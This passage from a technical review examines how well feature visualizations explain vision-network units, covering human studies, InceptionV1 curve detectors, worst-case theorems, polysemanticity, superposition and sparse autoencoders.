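The constant α sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the prediction. They fitted it to a small part of the human data. Suppose the first photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.4 to the weak ones, while the second has 0.3 and 0.5. Then d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is −0.2. If α were 5, the predicted probability p would be 88%. The channel's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

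The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy across individual channels. The highest possible value was about 0.82, because about 30 answers per channel give only a rough estimate of human accuracy. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used the scores to pick the 42 untested channels predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, then tested 236 people on them. Accuracy was highest for the channels predicted to be easy, lowest for those predicted to be hard, and in between for randomly selected channels.

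They then computed the score for more than 70 million channels and similar units in 835 networks, using photographs as the reference images. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 scoring highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers had higher scores, which is consistent with the idea that more channels let each one represent a simpler pattern. However, width often changes with depth and other features of a network.

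One ResNet-50, measured throughout its training, scored above chance even before training began, when its channels seemed to respond mainly to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell during the rest of training while the network's accuracy increased. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple patterns that people recognise easily and later replaces them with more complex ones.

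DreamSim compares only the appearance of images and uses no information about the channel, yet the score based on it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow. This reveals a weakness of the task, because people may also solve many trials by matching appearances, without forming an idea of what excites the filter. A high score means that the photographs at the two ends of the range look different, which can be true even of a random filter that responds to blue.

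Whether more accurate networks are easier or harder to interpret depends on the measure of interpretability. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates how clear a channel's example images are and whether they represent several unrelated things, and checks these measures against human judgements. It finds that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable, whereas the 2024 score tends to be higher for less accurate networks. Both approaches rate vision transformers low.

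### Tests of newer optimised images

Most of the human evidence concerns Olah and colleagues' method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the study in which MACO's images helped people more than older optimised images did. The study's design closely follows that of the earlier tests. It recruited 191 people online and assigned each to one of four conditions. All the reference images were grids of four optimised images, so the experiment can show an improvement over earlier methods but not whether MACO's images are as useful as photographs.

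The user study for *VITAL* compares its images of inner neurons with MACO's. Photographs would be an especially important baseline for VITAL, because it fits each image to the patches that most excite the neuron. If VITAL's images help people more than MACO's do, some of the benefit may come from information that the patches would have shown directly.

The ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected for their diffusion method measure how clear the images are, not whether they help people predict a filter's response. The raters also described in a few words the idea that each set of images shared. Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, did the same task as the human raters and also rated the diffusion method highest.

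Clear images that lead to similar descriptions are useful only if the descriptions are correct. If the diffusion model added a road to every image for a wheel filter, all six raters could write "cars on a road" and wrongly expect the filter to respond to a car whose wheels are hidden. Zhou and colleagues could test this by asking the raters to use their descriptions to pick which new photographs the filter would respond to, including some with the wheels covered.

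### The deconvnet and guided backpropagation

None of these experiments tested pictures from the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Borowski and colleagues list human studies of explanation methods up to 2020, and theirs is the only one that concerns features inside a network. The deconvnet does not appear on the list. One study on the list, by Biessmann and Refiano in 2019, includes guided backpropagation, but it concerns the classification of face photographs, not the response of a hidden filter. Its participants were most confident when they saw the guided backpropagation pictures.

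The tests designed for optimised images would need changes to evaluate these methods. A deconvnet or guided picture comes from a particular photograph and may partly redraw it, so participants might choose correctly just by recognising a dog in the picture. A fair test would show the same photographs to three groups. The first group would see only the photographs, the second would also see guided pictures of the chosen filter, and the third would also see guided pictures of another filter in the same layer. If the second group were no more accurate than the other two, the chosen filter's pictures would have added nothing useful about that filter to the photographs.

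## Whether an optimised image represents a filter's response to photographs

People who see a filter's optimised images do better than chance at picking out the photographs that excite it most. This does not show that the pattern in the images also drives the filter's response to ordinary photographs. The most detailed evidence that it can do so comes from a small group of filters in InceptionV1.

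### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten filters in an early layer called 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, and together they cover almost the full circle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the radius of these curves as about 60 pixels.

*Curve Detectors* divides the idea that its ten filters detect curves into four claims: that curves cause the response, that many kinds of curve do so, that each filter has no important second function, and that the filters are rotated versions of one detector. An optimised image mainly supports the first claim. For these filters, optimisation always produced curves, even when the program rewarded it for producing different kinds of image.

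Cammarata and his co-authors doubted that such extreme images represent a filter's ordinary behaviour, since a filter could also respond weakly to something quite different. They therefore looked at photographs from the whole range of responses of one filter, number 379:

| Response before the ReLU | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or at the wrong angle |
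| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs and some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

Many of the photographs that most strongly excited filter 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check this, "Curve Detectors" multiplies each response in the layer below by the weight that connects it to filter 379. The products are exact contributions to the filter's response before the ReLU, because that response is a weighted sum. The paper then optimises images to excite the lower filters in proportion to these contributions, and the resulting images show curves.

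Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the filter's responses. His labels matched the responses well, but he had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the filter. The pictures of the contributions revealed faint curves in many of these images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the lower filters are curve detectors, so a picture made from their contributions will tend to contain curves whatever activated them in the photograph.

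Filter 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and most of those responses are weak. The article therefore weights each case by the size of its response. Suppose a filter's response is 1 for 9% of cases, 20 for 1% and 0 for the rest. The strong responses are a tenth of the active cases but contribute 0.20 of the average response of 0.29, or 69%. By this measure, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves account for 55% of filter 379's output. Cammarata and his co-authors attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, but that is a large share to explain that way.

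Drawn curves give clearer evidence because they contain no clocks or other objects. The drawings that produced the strongest responses had about the same angle and curvature as the optimised image, and they raised the response up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour made little difference, and straight lines and sharp corners had a weaker effect. But barely visible changes in a drawing could move the response by several standard deviations, so calling the filter a "detector" overstates its stability.

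Researchers rotated photographs to test whether the filters form a family that responds to the same kind of curve at different angles. As a curve turned away from the angle that activated one filter most strongly, that filter's response fell off in a bell shape and the next filter's response rose.

The weights are consistent with these results. Each filter in 3b receives input from simpler curve detectors in the layer below. *Zoom In* displays the 5×5 weights that connect a simple detector to one in 3b with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the filter responds when short pieces of curve line up. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights. These displays multiply two convolutions together and ignore the ReLU between them, which can hide some influences.

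Finally, the researchers set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, using the method they had inferred from the trained network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that this detector and the trained filters respond similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and angles. This supports the researchers' account of how the filters work, although the test used drawings rather than photographs.

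Any of these tests could have contradicted the optimised images, and none did. But the filters are in an early layer, and curves are easy to draw and measure. Even for these filters, the optimised images contain short lines at right angles to the curve that nobody has fully explained. In the next layer, photographs showed that filter 406 responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Before that, it had looked like another curve detector with odd responses at two other angles.

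### Whether optimised images and photographs activate the same units

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared which units optimised images and photographs activate across the layers of InceptionV1. They optimised images for the units in the last layer because each represents a known class. If an optimised image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise a cat, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

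They chose ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each and excluded photographs that the network misclassified. For each pair of images, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of responses in a layer. They did this for most of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, then rescaled the average correlations:

similarity = (r − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

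Here r compares optimised images with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and r_different compares photographs of different classes. If r_same were 0.40, r_different 0.20 and r 0.22, the similarity would be 0.1.

In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was about as similar to an optimised image of a cat as to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

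Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because an optimised image can have unnatural colours and textures and still show the right object. But similarity was also low in the middle layers, where filters respond to more complex patterns and parts of objects.

Optimised images are also unlike anything the network saw in training, so Geirhos and colleagues checked whether unfamiliarity explained the result. They recalculated the two reference values using photographs from other collections, including NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were still much more similar to each other than an optimised image was to an ordinary photograph. Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore do not explain the result, though optimised images may differ more from normal photographs than NINCO's do.

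The scale may be too strict. Two photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, which raises r_same. If the sky does not affect the class score, a good optimised image would leave it out and therefore score below 1. The correlation also compares responses position by position, so an image with cat faces scattered across it gets a lower score even if it activates the right filters. But neither effect easily explains a similarity near 0 over so much of the network, because the correlation also reflects which filters are most active overall.

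The test covers class units in one network, so it does not contradict the results for the curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the pixels. High similarity would also not prove that an optimised image shows what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to grass and its image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image will pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

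Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter its optimised images with almost no effect on how it handles photographs.

### What the maximum reveals about other responses

Even a perfect search finds only the image with the highest response. Geirhos and colleagues proved that finding it guarantees little about the filter's response to other images. They consider functions f that take pixel values between 0 and 1 and return a response between 0 and 1. They assume that the viewer knows the images with the highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses, f_max and f_min. The viewer may use any fixed rule to predict f for every other image.

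One simple rule is to predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max every time. It is never wrong by more than half of the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a function f with the same two images and the same two responses for which

largest error ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

An example with a single pixel x shows why. Take the functions f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x):

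| Pixel x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, however, one responds with 0 and the other with 1. A prediction of 0.8 would be wrong by 0.8 for f₁ and by 0.2 for f₂, and no prediction is within less than 0.5 of both. (The functions also reach their extremes elsewhere, but giving the flat parts a tiny slope would remove these ties and hardly change the result.)

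If x measures how closely an image resembles the optimised image, f₁ describes a filter that responds only to close matches, and f₂ describes one that responds fully even to a partial match. Both filters would have the same optimised image. A photograph halfway along the x scale would distinguish them, so the curve detector study needed photographs from the whole range of responses.

Knowing more about the function does not always help:

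| What the viewer knows about f | Largest error that remains possible, as a share of the range |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | 50% |
| It never falls as the pixels get brighter, or never rises | 50% |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | At least 25% |
| It is a weighted sum of two pixels plus a constant | 50% in some cases |
| It is a straight line in one pixel | 0% |

A second theorem covers the easier task of predicting whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A correct prediction is also impossible to guarantee for the functions in the first three rows. Prediction becomes possible if one knows that the response changes slowly enough between images.

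A first-layer filter's best patch is proportional to its weights when the norm of the image is limited. The theorem instead limits each pixel to a fixed range, so its result for weighted sums does not conflict with this. Geirhos and colleagues note that a different limit could make weighted sums predictable.

These theorems describe the worst case. They do not show that optimised images usually mislead, and they are consistent with experiments in which people did better than chance. A person's expectations may suit many of the filters that training produces, but the optimised image does not show which ones. The proof also covers trained networks, but it relies on training data chosen to produce the required functions. How often networks trained on photographs contain such functions is an open question. The argument also applies to showing people only the few photographs that produce the highest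 responses.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler filters are easier to interpret. For 84 channels of InceptionV1, they started from photographs that strongly excited the channel and measured how much the gradient changed direction between the first optimisation steps. People in an earlier experiment had tended to understand a channel better when its gradient turned less (the correlation between turning and accuracy was −0.36). The straightness of the whole optimisation path had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02), so support for the idea is only preliminary.

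### When a filter has several preferences

A single optimised image is even less informative if a filter responds to several kinds of image. *Zoom In* describes filter 55 in InceptionV1's layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its optimised images show whiskers, shiny car fronts and furry legs, with no sign of a subtle property common to all three. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of content.

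Suppose a filter's strongest response is 10 to a cat face, 9 to a car front and 8 to a leg. An ordinary search ends at whichever peak its starting image leads to. The nine photographs with the strongest responses may all show cats, in which case a viewer would not learn that the filter also responds to cars.

The different patterns a filter responds to are sometimes related. InceptionV1 has separate filters for dogs' heads facing left and right, and a later filter combines them to respond to both. The later filter's optimised image has an impossible geometry because it mixes different views, but "dog head" still describes the filter well.

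Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, made a separate optimised image for each type of image that activates a unit. For example, the class unit for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of produce and a shop seen from the street. They show eight images for this unit and report that separating the types gives more natural colours and a more coherent overall structure. Such a set shows that the unit responds to several types of image, but not how much each type contributes to its responses to ordinary photographs.

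### Random directions that look meaningful

A clear set of images is also weak evidence that an individual filter has a special role. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) compares single units with random combinations of units from the same layer. Write r for the list of responses in the layer and v for a list of random weights. The combined response is

v·r = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + …

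A direction is a weighted sum of the units' responses. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. If three units have responses (3, 1, 0), the first unit's value is 3, and the direction with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

Szegedy and colleagues first tested this on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. The images with the highest values for a single unit had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the upper left, but those with the highest values for a random direction seemed to have just as much in common. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

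One possible reason is that similar images produce similar lists of responses, and therefore similar values in any direction. The highest values in almost any direction may then come from a group of similar images. Szegedy and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, so they could have missed a moderate advantage for single units. Single units also differ from other directions because the ReLU acts on each unit separately.

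The evidence for curve detectors goes beyond the similarity of their optimised images. Their weights form a curve, and as a photograph rotates, the strongest response passes from one filter to the next. A filter supported only by a few striking optimised images lacks this evidence. The obvious control is to optimise images for random directions in the same layer and compare them with the filter's images.

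### Visualising learned directions instead of filters

If random directions can look meaningful, some directions may describe a layer better than its individual filters. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats a layer's responses as a combination of features, each corresponding to a direction. A network can store more features than it has filters, which is called superposition. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer has a filter for cars, but the next layer spreads this information over several filters that mainly respond to dogs.

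Two units are enough to store three features:

| Image contains | r₁ | r₂ | Dog A = ReLU(r₁ − r₂) | Dog B = ReLU(r₂ − r₁) | Car = ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both units are polysemantic because each responds to cars and to one kind of dog. The next layer can still separate the three features unless both kinds of dog appear in the same place, because the two units then respond much as they would to a car. This arrangement saves filters and works well if the features rarely occur together.

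An optimised image for the first unit could show either dog A or a car. Maximising r₁ − r₂ instead of r₁ removes the car, because a car raises both responses equally. But choosing a direction does not always remove the ambiguity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that, with more features than dimensions, some feature directions must be polysemantic too. In this example, the direction for dog A is (1, 0), which also responds to the car.

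A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns useful directions from a layer's responses. It converts the responses r into a list of features z, then rebuilds them as a weighted sum of learned directions:

r ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training the autoencoder uses the same kind of objective as the deconvolutional networks of 2010, with a penalty that keeps only a few features active for each image. To visualise a feature, the search maximises its value zₖ by passing the gradient back through the autoencoder into the original network.

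*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, particularly the curve detectors. The ten curve-detecting filters in layer 3b leave two large gaps in the range of angles, which made them a natural place to look for more features. Gorton found that at least some filters that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. A confusing optimised image may therefore mean that the filter is only one part of a feature.

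In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last pooling layer of an 18-layer ResNet. When he optimised an image for a feature associated with golf balls, round shapes appeared first and then the ball's dimpled texture. Another feature responded to churches and to petrol pumps with a tower-like shape, so he called it the "tower" feature.

Flovik also changed the weights of the network's final layer to test how the network uses the tower feature. Suppressing the feature lowered the accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected the accuracy for churches, and strengthening it raised the accuracy for petrol pumps. He suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. An optimised image could not have shown this difference. The test does not isolate the tower feature, though, because the edit rescales the weights of every channel the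 feature uses, and other features may use the same channels.

Zhou and colleagues' 2026 diffusion method also generates images for learned features instead of single filters. But learned features depend on researchers' choices, such as the number of features and the strength of the penalty. Flovik notes that their quality also varies with the autoencoder's design. A clear image of a learned feature therefore does not prove that the network itself uses that feature as a separate part of its calculation.

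*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any single number computed from the input, whether it comes from a channel, a direction or an autoencoder feature. The same evidence is needed in each case to claim that a unit detects something. Both its weak and strong responses should be to the proposed content, and other content should have little effect. "Detects curves" reasonably describes filter 379 in layer 3b because photographs, drawings and weights support it. "Detects cat faces" describes only some of the responses of filter 55 in layer 4e, and later layers need the responses of other filters to distinguish a cat from a car.
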